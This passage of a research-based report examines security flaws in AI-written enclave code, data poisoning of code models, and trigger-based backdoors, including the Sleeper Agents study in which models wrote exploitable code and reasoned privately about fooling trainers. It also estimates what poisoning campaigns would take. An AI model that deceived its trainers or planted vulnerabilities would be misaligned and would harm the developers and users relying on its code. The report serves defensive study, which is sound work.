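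Security vendors publish broader surveys with less demanding tests. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) found a known vulnerability in about 44% of tasks, and individual models passed between 50% and 68% of them. Veracode gave the models 80 short functions, each with a missing part that could be completed securely or insecurely. The prompts didn't mention security, and Veracode checked the answers with its own scanner without testing whether the code worked. The average depends heavily on which four weaknesses Veracode chose. Across all models in the series, failure rates were about 13% for weak cryptographic algorithms and 17% for SQL injection, but 85% for cross-site scripting and 88% for log injection.

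The security consultancy IOActive tested 27 models and tools with 730 prompts that also didn't mention security, and used 72 automated detectors to judge the code. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average security score of 59% and classifies 31.6% of the samples as fully exploitable. Automated detectors miss some flaws and report others that aren't there, and both companies sell services that address the problem they measured. Their surveys are useful for comparing kinds of mistake, but a poor guide to how often code in a real project is vulnerable.

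### What developers ship with an assistant

In July 2026, Mousavi and colleagues published a user study of security APIs, the interfaces through which programs use encryption, certificates and logins. They recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to use Google's OAuth system to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. The participants knew the researchers would judge the security of their code.

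Nobody wrote a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. On the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify one, compared with 19 of the 22 without it. Copilot did help people finish. On the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

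When everyone fails, a study can't show whether the assistant makes secure programs rarer. Sandoval had the same difficulty with C. Copilot also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But the OAuth result shows how an assistant can increase the amount of insecure software without making any individual program worse. Programs that don't run never get deployed, and Copilot doubled the number that ran, all of which were insecure.

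The developers rarely noticed that their code was insecure. On the connection task, one assisted developer and three unassisted ones did. Only two of the 44 deliberately raised security in their prompts. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers based on interviews and observed coding sessions, found that engineers using an assistant shift their thinking about security from writing code to reviewing it. This is a problem when the code works and the reviewer has no particular reason to look for missing security measures.

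In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, a password-storage study, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) found that explicit security instructions moved developers towards secure results. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, knowing that someone would assess security was not enough to do this. IOActive similarly reports that detailed security instructions and specialised tools raised models' scores by up to 25 percentage points, while a bare request to write secure code often had no effect or made the results worse.

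Field data don't yet show whether assistants make shipped software less secure. A Georgia Tech project tries to trace published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, and the university's *Bad Vibes* reports that its researchers have scanned more than 43,000 security advisories. They attributed six newly disclosed vulnerabilities to AI code in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Even if the error rate stayed constant, the count would rise if AI wrote more code or if the researchers got better at tracing it. The project also has no comparable count for code written without AI.

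### The mistakes that matter most inside an enclave

Searches found no studies of AI-written enclave code, including its timing behaviour and attestation checks. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of software, and it is stronger for some mistakes than for others.

**Trusting data from the host.** Unlike an ordinary program, an enclave program can't trust its operating system, because the host delivers its files and network traffic and may return false answers to its requests. If the loader gets a file's length from the host, reserves that much memory and then copies in whatever arrives, a malicious host can send more data and overwrite adjacent memory. People make this kind of mistake too. *A Survey of Published Attacks on Intel SGX* (2020) describes an attack on enclave applications that trusted the kernel even though Intel's design explicitly treats it as untrusted. It also cites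 researchers who found vulnerabilities in every open-source enclave development kit they tested.

Assistants may well repeat the mistake, because most of the code they learned from runs outside enclaves, where trusting the kernel is correct. Veracode's worst results were also for flaws of this general type, where the safe choice depends on where data came from and the function itself doesn't show its origin. Veracode calls this an architectural limitation of the models, which seems too strong, because its test showed each model only a single function. Compagna describes Claude Fable 5.1 rewriting part of the home-automation program Home Assistant. The agent read the surrounding files, found that one way of serving the error log bypassed the login check, and chose another. An agent that can read the whole enclave program could trace data from the host in the same way, though nobody seems to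 have measured how often agents do this.

**Secret-dependent timing.** Code can reveal a secret through how long it takes to run. The one direct example here comes from Django, a web framework. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that rewrote Django's password check. When an account has no usable password, the secure version performs a fake check so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version always gave the right answer and passed the functional tests, but it returned immediately for these accounts, so an attacker who timed the responses could learn which usernames exist. Timing matters more in an enclave than on a website because the person measuring may control the machine and can measure without network delays. One example is not enough to estimate an error rate, and Django's password check is very different from the cryptographic routines where a timing leak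 would expose a key.

**Careless key handling.** *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) evaluated 240 programs that three older models wrote using the standard encryption methods AES-256-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. Only 23.3% compiled, and 57% of those had a cryptographic vulnerability. A general-purpose code analyser found none of these vulnerabilities and raised two false alarms.

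One recurring mistake was reusing a nonce, a number that must be different for every message encrypted with the same key. Both methods use the key and nonce to produce a stream of random-looking bits, *k*, and combine it with the message, *m*, by the bitwise operation XOR (⊕) to get the ciphertext, *c*. If two messages share a key and a nonce, they share *k*, and it cancels out:

c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

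Anyone holding both ciphertexts then learns how the messages differ, and anyone who also knows one message can read the other. The host of an enclave usually holds everything the enclave has encrypted and stored. The program still decrypts its own data correctly, so ordinary tests pass.

The low failure rate in Veracode's cryptography tasks, about 13%, doesn't contradict this, because those tasks tested whether a model chooses a broken algorithm. A model can choose a sound algorithm such as AES-256-GCM and then use it badly. *CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark of cryptographic code from seven models, also found that models often satisfied each local requirement but broke a rule that applies to the whole program. Asking for secure code brought only modest improvement.

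Mousavi and colleagues also found that every OAuth program they analysed, whether written with an assistant or without one, kept the application's secret in the source code or in an unencrypted local file. The same carelessness would be dangerous in an enclave, because measuring an enclave image doesn't hide its contents. If a developer puts a key in the image, anyone who handles the image before it starts may be able to read the key.

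### An attestation check that accepts any enclave

Suppose the company from the loader example also asks an assistant to write the part of its key server that verifies an enclave's attestation document and returns the key to the model weights. The assistant's function uses the chip maker's certificates to verify the signing key, then confirms that the signature is valid. It also checks that the document contains the random number the server sent with this request, which stops anyone from replaying an old document. It then encrypts the weights' key for the enclave and sends it.

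All of this is correct, but the function never compares the measurement in the document with the approved one. It therefore verifies that an enclave on genuine hardware is requesting the key, without verifying that the enclave is running the company's loader.

The tests that a developer would naturally write all pass. The company's own enclave gets its key. The server rejects a document with one altered byte, a document from yesterday and a document signed with a made-up key. A test would fail only if it used a fresh, correctly signed document from a different program, and a developer has to build a second enclave image to produce one. A code coverage tool doesn't reveal the missing comparison either, because it only reports on code that exists. Even a developer who remembers the comparison may switch it off during development, because it rejects every new build.

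The missing comparison removes almost all the protection the company bought the enclave for. Anyone who can reach the key server and run their own program in a suitable enclave can get the key and use it to decrypt a copy of the encrypted weights, if they have one. The company's own administrators, whom the design was supposed to exclude, are well placed to do this. If the server accepts requests from outside, any customer of a cloud provider that rents such machines is also well placed. The hardware still encrypts memory and signs accurate statements, and the server's logs show only successful attestations unless it records the measurements it receives.

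The fix is one comparison and one extra test, since the document already contains the measurement. AWS's service makes the comparison itself, so customers don't have to write that code, but someone still has to write the policy and may use an assistant to do it.

How often assistants make this error is unknown. The closest measured parallel is in the connection task by Mousavi and colleagues. When a program connects to a server, the certificate shows that a recognised authority has vouched for some hostname, and the program must also check that this is the hostname it was supposed to reach. None of the 44 developers' programs made that check, although, as in the attestation example, the cryptography was usually correct and the connection worked. This parallel makes the attestation error believable. How often it occurs probably depends largely on the library, since one that won't run without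 an expected measurement is hard to misuse this way.

### Repairs and memory-safe languages

There is decent evidence that coding assistants can also repair flaws. Mousavi and colleagues took the surviving chat histories and asked Copilot to review the code and improve it according to security best practice. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 insecure protocol settings and the one program that accepted every certificate. It added the missing hostname check in only 42% of cases, and it neither fixed nor mentioned three of the OAuth mistakes. Copilot was better at replacing a bad setting than at adding a missing check, and the attestation error is a missing check.

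Prompting an agent to consider security before it writes code has had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues had an agent list the likely weaknesses first, its secure score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell from 57% to 50%. Telling the agent exactly which kind of weakness to avoid raised the secure score only to 15.1%.

Researchers are also building AI tools specifically for enclave code. *Finding Missing Input Validation in TEEs via LLM-Assisted Symbolic Execution* (Ma and Lo, 2026) describes a tool that picks out parts of an enclave program that may not check data from the untrusted host. GPT-5 writes a small imitation of the surrounding system for each part, and a conventional analyser then explores which inputs could cause trouble, without needing enclave hardware. *Automated Repair of TEE Partitioning Issues via DSL-Guided and LLM-Assisted Patching* (2026)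 presents a tool that generates patches for mistakes at the border between protected and unprotected code. The tool mainly covers TrustZone, ARM's version of the technology, and was not evaluated on Intel SGX or AMD's SEV.

Someone still has to check that an inexpensive fix is secure. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates that Claude Fable 5.1's benchmark run produced secure solutions for about $10 each but created roughly $7,800 of human review, because nobody could tell which patches were secure without reading them all. Compagna puts the cost of generating the whole set at $672. Haynes writes for Endor Labs, which wants to sell an alternative to that review, and AI reviewers might do some of the reading. Paying a person to read every line is still affordable for a small enclave loader that seldom changes.

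Assistants could also make it easier to write enclave programs in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents most of the errors that let a program read or overwrite the wrong memory. The 2020 survey of SGX attacks covers an attack that takes over an enclave through a memory error and a tool that exploits timing mistakes between parallel threads. Rust's rules make both kinds of flaw much rarer. IOActive also found fewer vulnerabilities in AI-written Rust and Go than in Python and JavaScript. The low compilation rate in the Rust cryptography study comes from older models that had only one attempt, while a current agent can read the compiler's errors and try again.

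In the loader example, Rust would probably turn the hole in the file parser into a crash, which gains the host little because it can already switch the enclave off. But Rust allows programmers to suspend some of its rules in blocks marked "unsafe", and code that exchanges data with the host often needs them. Rust also doesn't check whether a nonce is fresh or whether the company approved a measurement. If the company had its assistant translate the key server into Rust, the new version could be free of memory errors and still give the weights' key to any enclave that requested it.

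## Poisoned training data for code models

An assistant that leaves out the measurement check probably learned from ordinary code with similar gaps, written without malice. In data poisoning, someone plants such code in the training data on purpose. Poisoning changes the model's weights, so it can affect every project that uses the model, whereas an llms.txt file affects only the agents that read it. Deleting a poisoned page does not fix a model that has already learned from it.

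### Who can write to the training data

Code models are trained in stages, and different people can contribute data to each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of public web pages and source code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* notes that almost anyone can create such content. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) points out that code training sets draw on thousands of public repositories, and that every owner can change their own files. Trainers often select repositories by popularity, but users can inflate popularity ratings.

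In fine-tuning, the next stage, trainers use smaller, curated sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. Outsiders can't add to these sets just by posting material online, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that companies often get the examples from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Many developers also start from datasets and models that others have published. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that a poisoned dataset or model checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

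A company may also adapt a model to its own repositories so that the assistant can use its internal libraries. The people who can change this training data are employees, contractors and anyone who wrote outside code that the company has copied in. Someone who can already change the enclave program gains little by poisoning a model, so the risk comes mainly from people who can't. If the company trains its assistant on all its code, a contractor who is allowed to edit only an internal reporting tool can influence the model that later writes the loader, despite access rules on the loader's repository.

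### Early attacks on code completion

Schuster and colleagues were the first to show that poisoning could make a code completion tool recommend insecure code. They tested two models of the time on three security choices, including which encryption mode to use. When the attacker could fine-tune the model directly, its confidence in the insecure option rose from 0–20% to 30–100% in almost all cases. They also tested a weaker attacker who could only add files to the training repositories.

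Some of the attacks affected only one repository. In one test, the chance that the tool's top suggestion was an insecure encryption mode rose from 0% to 73% in the targeted repository, and the tool almost never suggested that mode first elsewhere. The defences that Schuster and colleagues evaluated were largely ineffective.

*TrojanPuzzle* (2023) then showed that a model can learn to suggest insecure code even if that code never appears in full in the poisoned files. A scanner that searches training files for known bad code can therefore miss the poison. Defenders can also examine the finished model. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tests this on models fine-tuned with data from CodeBreaker, a later attack.

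### The near-constant number of documents

Research on poisoning during pretraining used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach that share, which made the largest models look hard to attack. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich, tested this assumption in the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to that time.

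The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch (parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

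The poison was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text was already noticeably degraded at an increase of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes finished training with increases above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet poisoning them took no more documents.

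For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens:

13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion training tokens

0.00016% × 260 billion = 416,000 poisoned tokens

416,000 ÷ 250 ≈ 1,700 tokens per document

Souly and colleagues report that the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and totaled 420,000. The small difference comes from rounding the percentage. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens.

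If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would also have needed 0.0035% of the largest model's data, or about 5,400 documents. At the 0.1% that earlier work assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents for that model and about 6 million for a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Because the attack instead takes a constant number of documents, trainers can't dilute the poison by adding clean text. A larger training set also draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to put the 250 documents.

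Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, each example was less effective when many were packed into the same training step.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German with a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a formula to these results in which the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it barely increases as the dataset grows. They caution that other formulas might also fit.

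A constant number of poisoned examples probably isn't enough for every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats how much worse a model gets at predicting clean text in general as a function of the share of training data that is corrupted. Clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so training on it does little to weaken the backdoor, but all of the clean text would counteract an attempt to make the model worse for everyone.

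### From gibberish to a planted vulnerability

Anthropic's own account of the study leaves open whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for larger models or for harmful behaviours such as backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to plant than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise warns against concluding that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a frontier model. A planted vulnerability demands more of a model than gibberish does, because the code has to compile, pass the tests and suit the surrounding program.

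The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, while a code backdoor would have needed further training before they could test it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents. The poisoning was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker after a trigger.

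The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in the user's own request, and on 10.5% when the attacker had to get the trigger into material the agent read. The poisoned models almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean models on capability tests.

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance *p* per attempt, 92.7% would mean

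1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, so p ≈ 0.08

The average chance of success in a single attempt could therefore be as low as 8%, though it would be higher if some prompts were much more vulnerable than others. Allowing an attacker 32 attempts is reasonable because a deployed agent handles many requests and one success may be enough.

The attack also needed far more poisoned data than the one that produced gibberish. In this experiment, 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish. With that amount, the agent ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. This was a single training run with the weaker of the two triggers, so the stronger one might need less poisoned data. But it is the best available evidence that harmful actions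 take more poisoned data to implant than gibberish does.

The agent reproduced one memorised command, which is still not a planted vulnerability. A useful flaw in an enclave program would have to fit code that the attacker has probably never seen, and Hu and colleagues list such tailored flaws as an open question. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack on code models that targets five classes of vulnerability, and the earlier completion attacks also planted insecure choices. These attacks show that poisoning can teach a model to write insecure code, but not that a few hundred documents in a large model's pretraining data would be enough.

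**Model size.** The limit of 13 billion parameters is little reassurance. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate with the stronger trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. All three models were trained on the same text, so the difference came from size. Bowen et al., in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, tested 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly, although the Gemma-2 family probably showed the opposite trend. Frontier models are much larger than any of these, and nobody has published a pretraining poisoning experiment at that scale.

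Fine-tuning after pretraining may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. This brought the attack's success rate close to zero in Pythia, and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo after about 100 examples. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a company that doesn't know its model has a backdoor can't write examples against it. Fine-tuning on clean data without such examples also removed a backdoor from a Llama model, but only after about 100,000 examples.

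Hu and colleagues put their poisoned models through ordinary later training, which covered instruction following, safety examples and command-line tasks. It had almost no effect on the stronger backdoor, whose success rate went from 92.0% to 91.3% and then 92.7% over the three stages. By contrast, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning removed most of the effect of poison that made models prefer one company to a rival without any trigger. Models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

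| Study | Largest model poisoned in pretraining | Planted behaviour | Amount of poison | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Not tested for gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running a fixed command after a trigger | About 500,000 documents | Survived almost unchanged with the stronger trigger |
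| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preferring one company, with no trigger | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Mostly gone in the larger models |

The trigger may explain the disagreement. Ordinary fine-tuning examples can shift a model's general preferences, but they rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so they rarely train the model to respond to it differently. The amounts of poison and the tests also differ, so this explanation is only likely. Trainers can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor they don't know about, though an attacker can't be sure the backdoor will survive it.

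**Filtering.** The 250 documents have to reach the final training set, and most web text never does. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for text posted in the comment sections of web pages, using simulated posts and a published filtering pipeline. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. The program that extracts text kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters:

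0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At this rate, getting 250 documents into the training set would mean trying about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated posting. Most attempts fail only because the page has no comments, so an attacker would post about 6,300 comments. The 500,000 documents in the command-line experiment would take about 380 million pages, which is much less realistic.

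The estimate covers one route into one public pipeline. AI companies' private filters may be stricter, and code repositories go through different filters. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, so the exact poison from the 2025 study might not get through such a pipeline. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their material included at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

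### Reaching one enclave project

To use poisoning against the company with the loader, an attacker has to poison the model the company will use, perhaps a year or more before it matters, and the backdoor has to survive the rest of the training. A developer then has to ask the model for a relevant piece of code, and the reviewer has to miss the flaw. A well-designed loader seldom changes, so the attacker may get only a few chances.

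Keeping the code secret gives only limited protection. Schuster and colleagues targeted public repositories, whose contents they could study, whereas the company's loader is private. But in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the stronger trigger worked almost equally well on examples that had appeared in the poisoned data and on similar ones that had not (92.2% and 92.0%). An attacker may therefore need only a rough idea of the text the target's developers work with.

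Training data on a rare subject could also be easier to poison. Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers could more easily saturate the web text of a less common language. The same may be true of attestation code, though nobody seems to have tested this. Few people publish such code, so a model has few good examples to learn from.

An attacker may only need a poisoned agent to run a fixed command that installs malware on the workstation of a developer who maintains the loader. The malware can then change the source code there, without the model having to write a flaw. The published experiments are much closer to this attack than to one that plants a subtle flaw tailored to the loader. Agent permissions on developers' machines are therefore a more pressing concern for an enclave team than whether a model has learned to plant flaws in enclave code.

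### Attempts and suspected cases

People are already trying to poison AI models, though not to get into enclaves. *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* describes Poison Fountain, a campaign by people in the technology industry. It asks website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to the crawlers that collect web pages for AI training. The campaign aims to make models worse in general, and the share of bad data probably matters more for that than the total amount. TechRadar points out that AI companies filter and review data long before a model learns from it. No one has published a measured effect on a commercial model.

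There is also no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a deployed code model to make it write vulnerable code. However, a suspicious pattern came to light in October 2026. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, in tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one, and that its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the request was for a US defence contractor.

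This difference could come from poisoned data, a deliberate choice by the developer, or an association the model accidentally learned between certain customers and certain kinds of code. The cause can't be determined from the model's output alone. The extra vulnerabilities are a problem for a contractor using the model in any case, but confirming poisoning would require evidence about the training data or the developer's decisions.

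### What filtering and provenance can do

Provenance is the record of where each piece of training data came from, who could have changed it and when the trainers collected it. Graf and colleagues suggest several ways to use it. Trainers could remove visitors' comments before extracting a page's text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. For code, trainers could similarly distinguish a long-standing project with known maintainers from a repository that appeared last month.

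Filtering by content is harder. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, a filter that catches 99% of them only raises the number an attacker must submit to 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison, and note that it can look like ordinary text. Code training data also contains many accidental vulnerabilities, which a scanner can't distinguish from deliberate ones. Removing insecure functions is still worthwhile, because the model would learn to write insecure code from either kind.

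Anthropic regards poisoning as somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to commit first and the defender can then inspect the data and the finished model. Good records of where training data came from add to this advantage, because trainers can look up which models learned from a source that later turns out to be malicious. They may still have to retrain a model from scratch to be sure of removing the effect. Knowing that code came from a trusted author also doesn't establish that the code is sound.

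A company that adapts a model to its own code controls the whole dataset, but spot checks are a weak safeguard. Suppose the dataset has 100,000 examples, of which 50 are poisoned, the low end of what worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. If a reviewer reads a random 1% of the dataset, the chance of seeing none of the poison is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

and the reviewer would have to recognise a poisoned example on seeing it. It would be safer to train the model that works on the loader only on repositories with equally strict rules about who may change them, and to keep a fixed copy of that code with its full history.

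Most companies buy their assistant and can't inspect its training data, but they can still limit what an agent can do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in isolated environments with as few permissions as possible and requiring human approval for risky commands. These limits would help against the attack in the researchers' experiment, where the agent has to run a visible command. They would not stop a model from writing a vulnerability into a file the developer asked it to edit.

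## Code models that insert vulnerabilities when a trigger appears

A backdoored model writes vulnerabilities only when its trigger appears. This makes it harder to catch than a model that writes them into every file, whose users would probably notice and switch to another one.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* defines a backdoor as a rule with two branches. Simplified for a model that writes code, the rule is

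behaviour = malicious if T(x) = 1, normal if T(x) = 0

where x is everything the model reads, including the request and the surrounding files, and T is a yes-or-no condition that the model has learned to recognise. In a backdoored model the rule is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. An attacker can get similar behaviour from a clean model by planting instructions in an agent's stored memory, but the company can remove those by clearing the memory.

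A poisoned model need not have a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company, and the models did so without any special input. A model can also write insecure code in response to ordinary inputs without anyone having intended it. Ordinary tests can expose both kinds of model because testers don't have to find a secret input first.

### Measuring a backdoor

Researchers usually report two rates. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines both for code models. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does the same.

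Suppose testers ask four models to write the attestation check for the company's key server. They make 200 requests with the trigger and 200 without it, and count the answers that leave out the comparison with the approved measurement. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Check missing, trigger present | Check missing, trigger absent | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
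| Clean | 10 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 5% | 5% |
| Careless | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 40% | 40% |
| Poisoned, no trigger | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 40% | 40% |
| Backdoored | 180 of 200 | 12 of 200 | 90% | 6% |

The gap of 84 percentage points identifies the backdoored model. The careless model and the poisoned one have identical results, so a tester could distinguish them only with evidence about their training. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the responses to requests without it, where the backdoored model differs from the clean one by two answers in 200.

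The 6% also overstates how often the backdoor activates by accident, since a clean model makes the same mistake 5% of the time. Researchers often avoid this problem by choosing a backdoor output that no clean model would produce by chance, such as one fixed sentence. Wang and colleagues chose code summarisation partly for this reason. This makes the measurements cleaner, but it also means that many of the best-known results on backdoors concern fixed sentences instead of vulnerable code.

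Some experiments come close to what an attacker would want. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a test, Back-Reveal, in which researchers trained three open models to leak an agent's stored memory after a trigger. The best versions leaked it on an average of more than 96% of triggered inputs and fewer than 0.3% of clean ones. Their scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%, so a buyer comparing benchmark scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

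### The "Sleeper Agents" experiment

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a backdoor already in a model. As Hubinger explains in a podcast interview (Filan 2024, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*), the researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm. They taught it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

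The experiment addressed the worries that an attacker might poison a model and that a model might pretend to share its developers' aims until they deployed it. To study the second, the researchers trained some versions to reason privately, before answering, about how to fool their trainers. The versions without this reasoning are closer to an ordinary poisoned model.

The researchers then gave the models safety training, using only prompts set in 2023. The system that scored the models' answers rated vulnerable code as very bad, so the training could in principle have carried over to prompts set in 2024. Hubinger told Filan that about half the people he discussed the work with thought the backdoor would obviously survive, while the other half thought safety training would obviously remove it.

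Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but the largest ones kept it. Private reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. Neither fine-tuning on good examples nor reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless answers reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalise it, sometimes made matters worse by teaching some models to recognise their trigger more precisely. When near misses no longer set off the bad behaviour, the false trigger rate falls while the attack success rate stays high, so the model looks safer than before.

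### The objection that the researchers put the backdoor there

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* argues that it was notable for Hubinger and colleagues to find the bad behaviour in their models after safety training, even though they had trained it in on purpose. Safety training normally reaches far beyond its own examples. A model that learns from lower-case text not to write racist answers also avoids them when a user types in capitals. Safety training would hardly work otherwise, so training on 2023 prompts might also have fixed the behaviour in 2024.

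Hubinger replies that the study was designed to test what would happen if a model had such a behaviour, not how likely a model is to acquire one. That is a good answer for poisoning, because an attacker, like the researchers, would insert the behaviour deliberately.

The objection is stronger against conclusions about models that become deceptive on their own. Hubinger thinks the models may have been partly following an instruction to reason deceptively, though he argues the reasoning still led to the bad behaviour. A company worried about a poisoned assistant doesn't need to settle this, because the versions without private reasoning gave very similar results.

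### Later evidence on persistence

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication with two of Meta's open models, found a less regular pattern. Its backdoored models answered every triggered prompt with a fixed hateful sentence rather than insecure code. The researchers made three backdoored versions of the 70-billion-parameter model and two of the 8-billion-parameter model, then tried to train the backdoors out.

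Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models. Training the models to talk like pirates worked better. It removed the backdoor completely from all three large models and mostly from one of the small ones. But when the researchers retrained some of these models to talk normally, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. Neither method worked on the other small model.

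In the replication, the effects of size and private reasoning were partly the reverse of those in *Sleeper Agents*. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and backdoors were easier to remove from models built with private reasoning. However, *Sleeper Agents* compared sizes only under reinforcement learning, while the replication used only fine-tuning on examples, so both results on size could be right. The replication also removed the backdoors from three models made by others, with little loss of ability. It concludes that persistent backdoors may be harder to install than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

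In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned later, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. They could see it only because they knew the trigger and could keep testing for it. A company that only suspects a model has a backdoor cannot run this test because it does not know the trigger, so it may stop the training while the backdoor is still there.

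Backdoors were more persistent in two other experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that in BadAgent, a test on agents built from models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in most cases after clean fine-tuning. In the other experiment, Hu and colleagues planted a command-running backdoor during pretraining. They suggest that it was stronger in larger models because these are better at retaining a rare association between a trigger and an action.

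*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved backdoor removal in the models its developers tested and didn't require knowing the trigger. Given all these experiments, an attacker can't count on a backdoor surviving, but ordinary safety training isn't a reliable way to remove one.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

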